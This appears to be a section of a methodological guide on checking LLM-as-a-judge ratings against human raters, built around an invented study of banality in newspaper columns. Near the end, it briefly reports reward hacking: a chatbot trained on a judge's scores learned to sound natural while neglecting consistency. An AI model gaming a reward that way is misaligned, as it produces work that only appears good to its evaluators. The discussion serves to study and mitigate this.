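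The allowance can decide the result. Say the judge is at least as close as A on 60 of 100 sentences, and A is at least as close as the judge on 55. With an allowance of 0.15, the p-value is about 0.02 and the judge beats A, before the correction for several readers. Without an allowance, the p-value is 0.29. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance for four models on ten data sets, nearly all the models failed with allowances below 0.05 and nearly all passed with allowances above 0.3. Researchers should therefore choose the allowance before they see the results. The allowance is higher for experts because they cost more, so a judge that passes against experts has met a looser standard of closeness.

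On eight of the ten data sets, at least one zero-shot judge passed the test. In the data set most like a banality study, 13 people rated the quality of prompts from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at only 0.41. GPT-4o-mini beat 12 of the 13 raters.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the test is easy to pass when people disagree. Even a judge that gives every sentence the overall average rating can pass. If the readers are equally reliable and correlate with each other at less than 0.5, this judge will be closer to the remaining readers than the left-out reader is on more than half the sentences. The left-out reader's random errors are then larger than the error from ignoring differences between sentences. Such a judge would fail a correlation test, because constant ratings can't match anyone's ranking of the sentences. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's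 at 0.46, so they did reflect the prompts' quality to some extent.

Calderon and colleagues' test also requires the same people to rate many of the same items, which rarely happens in crowdsourced data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their program draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this many times with resampled items. The judge passes if the researcher can be confident that disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, rises by less than 10%. If people's alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and must stay below 0.66, so alpha must stay above 0.34.

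By a rough calculation, a judge that always gave the average rating would halve alpha. If human alpha were below about 0.17, even that loss would be within the allowance. This supports Omar and colleagues' advice to use the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement among the copy-editors in the slop study was well below that level.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. Choosing the best of five prompting techniques for each judge raised this to 47%, though some of the increase may come from selecting prompts that did well by luck. Success depended mainly on the task, and about 100 items were often enough.

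### One judge, two kinds of text

Nagl and colleagues applied a version of Calderon and colleagues' test that uses a single expert's grades as the standard, in this case those of the person who wrote the exam question. The test compared how far GPT-5.4-mini and each of five reviewers were from the expert's grade. GPT-5.4-mini passed on the solutions written by people, where it beat three of the five reviewers, but failed on the machine-written solutions, where it beat none.

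The results on the two sets of solutions differed less than "pass" and "fail" suggest. GPT-5.4-mini was at least as close to the expert as the reviewers were on 55% of the solutions by people and 47% of the machine-written ones. There were also half as many machine-written solutions, which made it harder for the model to beat any reviewer on them. The gap was wider, at 62% and 41%, when closeness was measured to the other reviewers instead of the expert.

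Other figures also suggest that the judge was weaker on machine-written text. Its correlation with the reviewers' average on that text was 0.64, while the formula for one more rater gives about 0.77 for another reviewer. But each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 solutions of a given kind, far fewer than Calderon and colleagues recommend. Nagl and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.95 for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate and describe its pass as promising but not established. They also call the 0.20 allowance they used with the expert the stricter choice, although a larger allowance makes the test easier to pass. An allowance of 0.15 gave the same decision.

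A researcher who wants to know whether chatbots write more banal columns than journalists should therefore check the judge separately on chatbots' and journalists' sentences. A check that used only journalists' sentences could miss an error in how the judge rates chatbots' sentences, which would affect the comparison.

### When the check goes badly

Kanaan and colleagues reported a disappointing result when they checked GPT-4o-mini's ratings against human judgement. The model had accepted or rejected thousands of machine-written claims by estimating how credible and shareable an average reader would find them. Two people then compared 200 pairs of claims on the same topic and chose the more trustworthy claim in each. They agreed on 87% of the pairs, so they shared a fairly clear standard.

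In 56 of the pairs, the judge had accepted one claim and rejected the other. The two people agreed on a winner in 46 of these, and they preferred the judge's choice in 29, or 63%. Tossing a coin 46 times would give a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. The true rate could plausibly be between 49% and 75%, so the check doesn't settle whether the judge does better than chance. The researchers would have needed about 115 such pairs to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 63% from a coin toss.

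The judge also agreed only weakly with people on 180 individual claims. The two people's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.44, while the judge's credibility score correlated with their average at only 0.22. By the formula for one more rater, a third person's ratings would have correlated with that average at about 0.52. Correcting for noise in the human ratings raises the judge's correlation only to about 0.28, so disagreement between the two people can't explain the weak result.

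The pairs may have been an unfair test because most of the judge's rejections were based on a prediction that people wouldn't share the claim, whereas the human raters considered only trustworthiness. People could therefore prefer a dull but believable claim that the judge had rejected. Similarly, a check on banality would be hard to interpret if the prompt described banality as "obvious or badly written" but the readers' instructions mentioned only obviousness.

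Kanaan and colleagues kept using the judge to filter items for their collection, but decided not to use its verdicts to measure how deceptive a claim was.

### Do people and models find the same items hard?

A model that matches people fairly well overall may still have trouble with different items from the ones people disagree on. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in SummEval. Seventeen open models with up to 14 billion parameters rated 1,600 of its summaries on all four criteria, as eight people had already done.

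Cong and colleagues fitted a statistical model, the many-facet Rasch model, to each group's ratings separately. If *P*(*c*) is the probability that a rater gives the rating *c*, then

> ln(*P*(*c* + 1) / *P*(*c*)) = quality of the summary − strictness of the rater − strictness of the criterion − threshold for the step from *c* to *c* + 1

From this they calculated the rating to expect from each rater for each summary and criterion. They call the average gap between the expected and actual ratings *residual hardness*, and use it to measure how hard an item is to judge. If the expected ratings are 4, 3 and 4 and the actual ones are 5, 1 and 4, the hardness is (1 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 1. If everyone rates a summary as expected, its hardness is 0, even if the summary is bad.

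The two groups' estimates of the summaries' quality correlated at 0.37, but their hardness scores correlated at only 0.15. The rank correlations between the three human experts and the seven largest models differed more, at 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for hardness.

Some of this contrast is probably due to noise. Each summary's quality estimate draws on 32 human ratings, from eight people on four criteria, while each hardness score draws on only eight. With the experts alone, the numbers fall to 12 and three. When Cong and colleagues averaged hardness over the four criteria, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.28, as expected if noise had been lowering it. The low correlations therefore don't prove that what is hard for people is almost unrelated to what is hard for models.

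The differences between criteria are firmer evidence, because they are based on averages over 1,600 summaries. Cong and colleagues counted an item as hard if its score was above the median for its group. For consistency, which involves checking a summary against its article, 75% of the items were hard for the models and 51% for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for people. Banality, like coherence, depends on an overall impression of the text. If it follows the same pattern, judge models will often agree with one another about sentences on which readers disagree.

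Cong and colleagues suggest sending people the items that are likely to be easy for them but hard for models. Simple features such as length and the number of digits helped only modestly to predict which items these were. Given one such item and one other, the prediction picked the right one 63% of the time. Having readers check only the sentences on which several judge models disagree would be risky for banality, because it would leave out the sentences on which the models agree with each other but not with readers.

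## What is the right rating when people disagree?

People rarely all give the same rating for a subjective quality, so researchers usually compare the model's rating with the average of the human ratings. Whether the average is the right standard depends on why the raters disagree and what the ratings are for.

### Three reasons for disagreement

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. A reader in a hurry may give the same sentence a 4 today and a 2 next week. Some comes from an unclear question, as when one reader takes "banal" to mean worn-out wording and another takes it to mean a worn-out thought. The rest is a real difference in taste or knowledge. Two readers can disagree about whether the proverb "Fall seven times, stand up eight" is stale without either being wrong, if one grew up with it and the other has never heard it.

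Researchers can partly separate these causes. If they show readers some sentences twice and the readers contradict themselves, carelessness or indecision is part of the problem. If adding the instruction "judge the thought, not the wording" makes the ratings converge, the question was unclear. Disagreement that remains after both checks is probably real.

Averaging ratings from more readers works well when they disagree because some were careless. It works badly when the question is unclear, because the average then mixes answers to two different questions. When readers really do hold different opinions, the average is accurate but leaves out the disagreement, which may be what the researcher most needs to know.

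### Two sentences with the same average

Suppose ten readers rate two sentences for banality:

| Sentence | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation | Share of readers who give 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten 3s | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| B | five 1s and five 5s | 3 | 2 | 50% |

A judge model that rates both sentences 3 matches both averages, but no reader gave sentence B a 3. For that sentence, a 3 is also no closer to the readers' ratings than a 1 or a 5, because every number from 1 to 5 is, on average, two points from those ratings. A 3 is the best answer only if large errors count disproportionately, as they do when a researcher squares them.

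An editor who wants to cut anything many readers will find stale would cut B and keep A, so the share of high ratings is more useful to the editor than the average. A researcher comparing the average reaction to two newspapers can use the average rating of 3 for both sentences.

Small panels often miss a split like this. If half of all readers would give B a 1 and the other half would give it a 5, three randomly chosen readers will all give the same rating a quarter of the time.

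### When several ratings are defensible

A single reader may also find more than one rating reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It arises when the text lacks context or the definition of the quality is incomplete. Most studies still make raters choose one answer, and people and models may differ in how they choose among the reasonable ones.

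Suppose two groups of readers judge whether a proverb is banal. In the first, 70% accept only "no" and 30% accept only "yes". In the second, 40% accept only "no", 30% accept only "yes", and 30% accept both but lean towards "no". If everyone has to pick one answer, both groups produce 70% "no" and 30% "yes". Yet 60% of the second group consider "yes" reasonable, twice as many as in the first. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal this difference unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem right.

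For a yes-or-no question, the simplest solution is to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. But a five-point scale has 31 possible combinations of acceptable ratings, too many to list as separate options. Guerdan and colleagues instead let raters select every answer they find reasonable, and call the selected answers a *response set*.

The researcher then calculates the share of readers who accept each number. If three readers select {1}, {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the shares for the numbers 1 to 5 are 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 0 and 0. A judge that selects {1, 2} has shares of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean squared difference between its shares and the readers' is 0.07, compared with 0.20 for a judge that selects {2, 3}, so the first judge is closer to the readers. Response sets also help to identify why readers disagree. Readers have firm, opposite views if some select only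 1 and others only 5, but they probably need a clearer question if they select nearly every number.

Guerdan and colleagues applied their method to 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models. Their most striking result was on the toxicity of online comments, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge and Mistral Small the second worst when scored by forced choices, but Mistral Small was the best when scored by response sets. Claude's decisions then matched people's 30% less well than Mistral Small's did. The conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers nine models, reports that the largest such shortfall was 31%.

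However, the human response sets in this comparison came from a statistical model. The existing data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would also have accepted another answer. A sensitivity analysis with the same two judges shows how much the results depend on that assumption. The figures are the share of decisions on which the judge and the raters agreed, counting a label as applying if at least half of the raters accept it.

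| Assumed level of indeterminacy | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Claude is the better judge if indeterminacy is low, and Mistral Small is better if it is high. Mistral Small's rise from 0.06 to 1.00 suggests that it accepted the label for nearly every text. As the assumed indeterminacy grows, people accept the label for more texts, until a judge that accepts it every time is always right. Such a judge would be useless for finding the banal sentences in a newspaper. The experiment shows that relying on forced choices can lead researchers to pick the wrong judge, but only real response sets could show how often this happens.

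In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, going from one human rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied. A single rating under complete instructions worked as well as three under incomplete ones. Careless ratings harmed the choice of judge less than forced choices did, because rating errors affect every judge's score and so change the ranking of judges less.

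### Twenty-five ratings for each text

Few data sets have enough ratings per text to show how people's opinions divide. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 ratings of overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, for each of 750 chatbot replies to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time.

The work is better known for claiming that different language models give strikingly similar replies. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes much of the evidence for that claim, partly because the evidence includes no comparison with how much people's replies would vary. It doesn't criticize the human ratings.

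Jiang and colleagues compared the average human rating of each reply with scores from judge models, reward models (which developers use to score replies during training) and language models' perplexity. All three kinds of score generally matched the average rating less well when raters disagreed about a reply. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the average rating was 0.43 across all 750 replies, 0.37 on the most disputed 16% and 0.16 on the most disputed 4%.

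Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are poorly calibrated where people's preferences diverge. That may be true, but the fall in the correlations is weak evidence for it. The most disputed 4% contains only 30 replies, so the true correlation for GPT-4o could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes the correlation for the full set.

The way the researchers measured disagreement also makes a lower correlation likely. They used Shannon entropy, which is highest when raters choose all five numbers equally often. The average of such ratings is always 3, so highly disputed replies tend to have similar averages, which makes them hard for a judge to rank. If the averages were half as spread out as in the full set and GPT-4o's errors stayed the same size, its correlation would drop from 0.43 to about 0.23.

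Entropy also ignores the distance between ratings. Sentence B, with its 1s and 5s, has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a sentence that half the readers rate 3 and half rate 4. Ratings spread evenly over all five numbers have 2.3 bits. The most disputed replies in this study may therefore not be the ones that some people loved and others hated. The standard deviation is a better measure for finding polarising sentences.

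### Clear cases or clear qualities

Researchers who can't remove the disagreement can limit what they claim, for example by reporting separately how well the judge does on texts that people agree about. *Machine Bullshit* took this approach in two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants. The judge's verdicts matched the majority's 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the kind of bullshit, and 100% of the time when at least 80% of people agreed. One of the four kinds was "empty rhetoric", fluent text without substance, which is close to banality.

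Clear cases are easier for the judge because the obvious signs that lead people to agree also help it. If a judge is right on 75% of all texts, and on every one of the 20% that people find clear, it is right on only 69% of the remaining 80%.

A researcher also can't apply this filter to new texts without asking readers, because only their answers show whether 80% of them agree about a sentence. The judge is meant to avoid having to ask them about all ten thousand sentences. The result still has some value because it shows that the judge's ratings match people's in the clearest cases.

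The other option is to accept the judge for some qualities and not for others. Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026), in *STRIVE*, used language models to write and check sentences for psychology experiments. Each set pairs one event with four different people. A goalie catching a soccer ball with their hands on the field is clearly plausible, a referee somewhat plausible, a hockey player somewhat implausible and a ballerina clearly implausible. The four people also had to look different enough to tell apart in pictures.

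Eight student researchers in psycholinguistics rated 120 of these sentences for plausibility. Of six judge models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed a version of the alternative annotator test. But Baghel and colleagues treat the judge's verdicts on the visual question, which it bases on text alone, as a first filter that still needs a check with real images and experts. This caution matters even more for a quality on which people barely agree, because their ratings then can't show whether the judge is good.

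Even an approved judge can be weak on part of the scale. People disagreed most about sentences near the boundary between plausible and implausible, and the best judge correctly classified only 57% of the somewhat implausible ones, compared with 25% for guessing among four categories. The test included just 30 such sentences, so its true accuracy on them could be from about 39% to 73%. A judge of banality could similarly recognise greeting-card verse but fail on the sentences an editor would hesitate over.

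Restricting the claim to certain qualities is more useful, because a researcher knows in advance which quality a new text will be rated on. This works best when the report also shows how well the judge did on disputed items, as Baghel and colleagues' report does.

### Whose judgement counts

When readers really do differ, their average rating depends on who is in the sample. Suppose readers who know a proverb rate it 5 for banality and readers who don't know it rate it 2. The average is 2.6 if 20% of the sample knows the proverb and 3.5 if 50% does, and neither average matches the rating that either group gave.

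The researcher therefore has to choose a reference group, such as editors or a newspaper's own readers, before collecting ratings. Experts may still disagree, as the copy-editors did about slop. If a newspaper's audience includes groups with different backgrounds, the researcher can compare the judge's ratings with each group's separately to see whose reactions it predicts.

A judge may match some groups better than others. In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) warn that models learn mainly from English text by people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They report that the less a society fits this description, the less closely models' answers to psychological questions resemble those of its people. This evidence comes from old models and concerns answers to questionnaires,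 not ratings of texts. But there is good reason to expect the same problem in ratings of banality, because banality depends on what a reader has already heard. A judge could rate a proverb as fresh because it is rare in English, although readers elsewhere have heard it since childhood.

Naming the group in the prompt, as in "rate how banal this would seem to regular readers of Japanese newspapers", at least makes the question clear. Only ratings from those readers can show whether the model answers it correctly.

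### Predicting the spread of ratings

Instead of one number, a researcher could ask the model for the whole distribution of ratings, such as 50% 1s and 50% 5s for sentence B. The model's token probabilities also form a distribution, but they describe which digit the model is likely to produce, and may not match the proportions among readers. For the sentence "Grief gets quieter, not smaller", the invented model earlier gave a probability of 0.10 to the digit 5, which doesn't imply that 10% of readers would find the sentence extremely banal. For sentence B, a model could give the digit 3 a probability near 1 even though readers are split between 1 and 5.

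Repeating a prompt doesn't show how much people disagree, because each answer is sampled from the same probabilities. Abdurahman and colleagues compare this to asking one participant the same question many times. They gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire about moral values 1,000 times, with settings that made its answers as varied as possible, and compared the results with answers from people in 19 populations. The variance of the model's answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than that of people's, depending on the moral value, which makes the standard deviation about 7 to 11 times smaller. The researchers suggest that the model behaves as if such questions had a correct answer.

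Newer models may give more varied answers, but their ratings need to vary on the sentences that readers disagree about, and only on those. Thelwall and Yang found that asking the model to state the percentages in words isn't a reliable alternative.

A proper test of predicted spread needs many readers per sentence, as in Jiang and colleagues' data, and it has to account for how the ends of the scale limit the spread. If a sentence's average rating is 4.8, the standard deviation can't exceed about 0.9, whereas with an average of 3 it can reach 2. A model that predicts only the averages will therefore appear to predict disagreement too. A fairer test would compare sentences with similar averages and check whether the model can identify the ones that divide readers.

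Another approach is to have the model imitate particular readers and combine the resulting ratings. The evidence is mixed. Abdurahman and colleagues doubt that simulated participants can yet reproduce the diversity of real ones. In Maier and colleagues' surveys, giving Gemini consumer profiles improved its ranking of products. But those results concern averages and distributions over whole surveys, so they don't show that any simulated consumer resembled the real person with the same profile.

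To test whether a model can predict one reader's ratings of banality, a researcher could collect that reader's ratings of 100 sentences, show the model 50 of them together with the reader's background, and have it predict the other 50. These would be few-shot ratings, not zero-shot ones. If the model has learned something useful about the reader's taste, its predictions should be closer to the reader's own ratings than the average of other readers' ratings is.

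## What can be concluded from thousands of ratings after a small sample has been checked?

Suppose readers have rated 200 of the ten thousand newspaper sentences, and the judge model's ratings correlate well with theirs. That correlation doesn't justify using all ten thousand ratings to say how banal the columns are, or whether chatbots write more banal columns than journalists. The judge's ratings can correlate well with the readers' even if they are too high or too low on average, and even if that error differs between the chatbots' columns and the journalists'.

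### When errors cancel and when they don't

In this invented example, two judge models rate columns by journalists and chatbots for banality:

| Author | Readers | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chatbots | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Difference | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

Judge A rates everything half a point too low, and the error cancels when the researcher compares the groups. Judge B is biased toward machine-written text, so it rates the chatbots' columns 1.1 points too low, which reverses the result. Statisticians call an error that differs between groups *differential error*. It can also create a difference where readers see none.

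The overall correlation barely shows the problem. If, within each group, both judges' ratings correlate at 0.60 with readers' ratings and all the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the overall correlation is 0.62 for judge A and 0.57 for judge B. A sample of 200 sentences is too small to tell these two correlations apart.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found a similar problem in real data. They reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils, in which human graders' essay scores had given an effect of 0.44. Scores from eight language models all gave positive estimates, but these ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Gemma-3-27B's estimate was closest to the human result, although its scores correlated less well with the human graders' (0.65) than those of the best-correlated model (0.73).

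Random error probably explains part of the shortfall. Researchers usually express such effects in standard deviations, and random error increases the standard deviation of the scores, so the same difference in points becomes a smaller effect. If Gemma had only added random error to the human scores, its estimate would have been about 0.44 × 0.65, or 0.29. Random error doesn't explain why Gemma's estimate was higher than that of a model with a better correlation.

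Random error in yes-or-no labels shrinks the estimated difference. Yang and Wang simulated a drug study with a true effect of 1.0, and labels with 15% random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other sets of labels, about 94% accurate but with errors mostly in one group of patients, gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

The direct check for differential error is to compare the judge's average error in each group, as *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* did for work produced with GPT and Claude models. This check needs many ratings. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, a sample with 100 sentences from each group measures the difference in average error only to within about 0.25 points, so a researcher who finds no significant difference can't rule out one of 0.2. It is therefore safer to correct for differential error even when the test finds no significant difference.

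### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for this. The model rates every text, people rate a random sample, and the researcher subtracts the model's average error in the sample:

> corrected mean = model's mean for all texts − (model's mean in the sample − people's mean in the sample)

Suppose the model's ratings of the ten thousand sentences average 3.4. In the sample of 200, its ratings average 3.5 and people's average 2.9, so the model rates 0.6 too high on average. The corrected mean is 3.4 − 0.6 = 2.8. This is slightly below the people's average of 2.9 because, judging by the model's ratings, the sample happened to be a little more banal than the whole collection.

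The uncertainty has two sources, the errors in the sample and the variation among all the model's ratings. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.9 and the model's ratings one of 1.0, then

> standard error = √(0.9² / 200 + 1.0² / 10,000) = 0.064

The human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, so the standard error from those 200 ratings alone would be 1.1 / √200 = 0.078. Reducing it to 0.064 with human ratings alone would take about 290 of them, so adding the model's ten thousand ratings reduces the standard error as much as adding about 90 human ones. If the model rated a million sentences, that number would rise only to about 100, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 errors.

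That gain is modest, but treating the model's ratings as correct would be much worse. The 95% interval would then run from 3.38 to 3.42, which looks very precise but is far from 2.8.

The correction works however biased the model is, provided that the sample is random, but it can make the result less precise if the model's ratings correlate weakly with people's. The standard deviations in the example imply a correlation of 0.64. If it were below about 0.46, with the same spread of ratings, the human ratings alone would give a more precise result. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model's ratings a weight between 0, which uses only the human ratings, and 1, which gives the original method. In the example, the best weight is about 0.69, which lowers the standard error to 0.060 and raises the gain to about 130 human ratings.

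To compare journalists with chatbots, the researcher applies the correction to each group separately. With 100 human ratings and 5,000 model ratings per group, judge B's misleading difference of −0.2 would become roughly +0.4, with a margin of error of about 0.25.

### Relating banality to several things at once

Often a researcher wants to know how banality varies with the author, topic and year together, which calls for a regression. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed *design-based supervised learning* for this. They first train a statistical model on the human-rated texts to predict people's ratings from the judge's ratings and other features. Each text in the sample then gets a corrected rating:

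> corrected rating = predicted rating + (people's rating − predicted rating) / probability of being in the sample

Texts outside the sample keep their predicted ratings. Suppose a sampled sentence has a predicted rating of 4 and readers gave it a 3. Since 200 of the ten thousand sentences are in the sample, the probability of being sampled is 0.02, and the corrected rating is 4 + (3 − 4) / 0.02 = −46. This makes no sense as a rating of one sentence, but the sentence represents 50 in the collection, and on average the corrections offset the prediction errors across the whole collection. The researcher then uses the corrected ratings in the regression.

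Sampling probabilities can differ between texts, as long as they are known and above zero. So a researcher could have readers rate more of the sentences that the judge rated extremely banal, without distorting the result.

Egami and colleagues also estimated how common various qualities were in collections of about 500 texts, using 100 human labels for each collection. Flan-UL2, an older open model, was right about misinformation in 78% of texts, but its uncorrected estimate was off by 9 percentage points, and its 95% interval almost never contained the true share. The correction removed the bias, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. For toxicity, where the model was right only 57% of the time, the correction removed a bias of 35 points, but adding the model's labels barely reduced the typical error, from 5.0 points to 4.9.

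Neither method makes the rating of a particular sentence more trustworthy, and both estimate only what people like the human raters would say.

### When the sample comes from another collection

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how correcting this year's results with last year's human ratings can go wrong when the labels are yes-or-no. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of banal sentences and 70% of the others. If half of last year's sample was banal, the judge labelled 60% of it as banal, 10 points too many. If 30% of this year's sentences are banal, the judge will label 48% as banal. Subtracting last year's 10 points gives 38%, which is still 8 points too high.

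Lee and colleagues use the judge's two accuracy rates instead:

> true share = (0.48 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30

This gives the right answer if the judge is as accurate on this year's banal and non-banal sentences as it was on last year's. That assumption would fail if, for example, more of this year's sentences came from chatbots and the judge missed their clichés.

The method also makes estimates less precise. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge equally accurate on both kinds of text must be right at least 85% of the time before it can beat having people label the same number of new texts. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on a benchmark of chatbot preferences, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

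### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often an uncorrected study reaches the wrong conclusion. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, such as detecting humour or political ideology, with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses that a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels. They use *LLM hacking* to mean a wrong conclusion that results from choices such as the model and prompt, whether or not the researcher intended it.

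When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Averaged over the two situations, the risk of a wrong conclusion was 31%, about the lowest of any model. For the smallest models it was 50%, only slightly better than the 53% for random labels.

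A dishonest researcher could get false results much more often by choosing among models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Even with only the seven best models, the figure was 70%.

These numbers may overstate the risk. The human conclusions are uncertain, and many errors occurred where a slightly different human sample might also have changed the conclusion. About half the hypotheses came from splitting the texts by keyword, not from categories in the original data. The numbers may also understate the risk for a study of banality, because they exclude texts on which human annotators disagreed, and such a study would lose much of its material if it did the same. Baumann and colleagues also found that high agreement among people did not predict a low risk, and that passing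 the alternative annotator test did not guarantee sound conclusions.

One study recommends relying on human labels where false discoveries matter most. With 100 human labels and no model, the false-discovery rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. But a small sample produces few false discoveries partly because it reveals few differences of any kind. Random labels had a false-discovery rate of 8% but missed 93% of the real differences. The correction methods also missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did.

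Another safeguard is to commit to the analysis before the model exists. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers publish their prompts, settings, analysis and a rule for which future models qualify, then use the first qualifying model released. They tested this on two tasks where there was no real effect to find. In about 73% of cases, a setup that had produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next.

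Part of that success comes from chance results failing to repeat. In one task, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries, and a result counted as false if it favoured the second day in at least 53 pairs. Chance alone would do that about 31% of the time, so any independent repetition would eliminate roughly 69% of lucky results. The protocol is still useful against such results, but it can't remove an error that models share. If the next model is also biased towards machine-written text, it will make the same mistake about journalists and chatbots, so the study still needs human ratings.

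### When the ratings select or train

An editor might use the judge to pick the least banal sentence from every ten. With the figures from the newspaper example, and assuming bell-shaped ratings, the judge's ratings of the chosen sentences would average about 1.9. Subtracting the usual error of 0.6 gives 1.3, but readers would rate them about 1.7. The correction fails because the judge's errors helped the chosen sentences score well.

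An earlier check of the ratings can stop being valid once a model is trained on them, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a reward model to recognise humanlike replies, and the version that ignored the conversation's context did reasonably well when tested alone. A chatbot trained on that version's scores learned to sound natural on the surface while neglecting logical consistency.

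In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), judge models compared sections of academic papers written by human experts with versions written by models such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.8. The judges preferred the models' versions in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the setup, so training on their verdicts would reward text like the models'. The researchers then refined the scoring rubrics on a set of expert-written sections, and these then favoured the human versions on new papers too. However, the researchers assumed that the experts' writing was better, and the new rubrics may work partly by identifying human style.

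Training on a judge's verdicts can work. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) found that yes-or-no verdicts from a judge model improved small models' creative writing, generally more than scores from a specially trained reward model did. The judge's prompt had been refined in a contest between a program that generated texts and one that looked for faults. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adapts the reward during training by adding penalties for exploits as they appear in creative writing and counselling.

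Reward models also have trouble with text unlike their training data. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes a reward model trained on machine-written paragraphs that writing students had edited. The model did not fully recognise better human writing until the researchers added work by award-winning authors to its training data. A researcher who trains a model to write less banal prose therefore needs readers to rate its output after training, and again after any further training.

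### What to report

In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) offer 45 questions for researchers who use judge models, including which setups they tried and rejected. *JudgeMoE* (2026) calls for reporting at least the range of the scores, the rule for extracting them, and whether they come from token probabilities or the written answer. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also includes whether the judge rated text by other models.

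It also matters whether the human raters saw the model's ratings. In an experiment with 350 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that people often adopted a model's suggested labels, which made the model look more accurate.

For the newspaper study, a report could cover the following:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Quality | The definition of "banal", and whose judgement counts |
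| Model | Exact version, dates of use, temperature and other settings |
| Prompt | Full text, with any rated examples |
| Scale and score | Whole numbers from 1 to 5, probability-weighted mean, rule for unreadable replies |
| Runs | Five per sentence, averaged |
| Other setups | Every model and prompt tried, with its results |
| Human sample | 200 random sentences, three newspaper readers each, working without the model's ratings |
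| Agreement | Among readers, and between the judge and readers, with margins of error |
| Correction | Average error in each group, and results before and after correcting for it |
| Selection or training | Any use of the judge to choose or improve the texts, and human ratings collected afterwards |

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) cautions that recording the model version and prompt doesn't guarantee that someone else will get the same ratings. If the researcher also publishes the individual ratings from the model and the readers, others can at least repeat the analysis when the model is no longer available.
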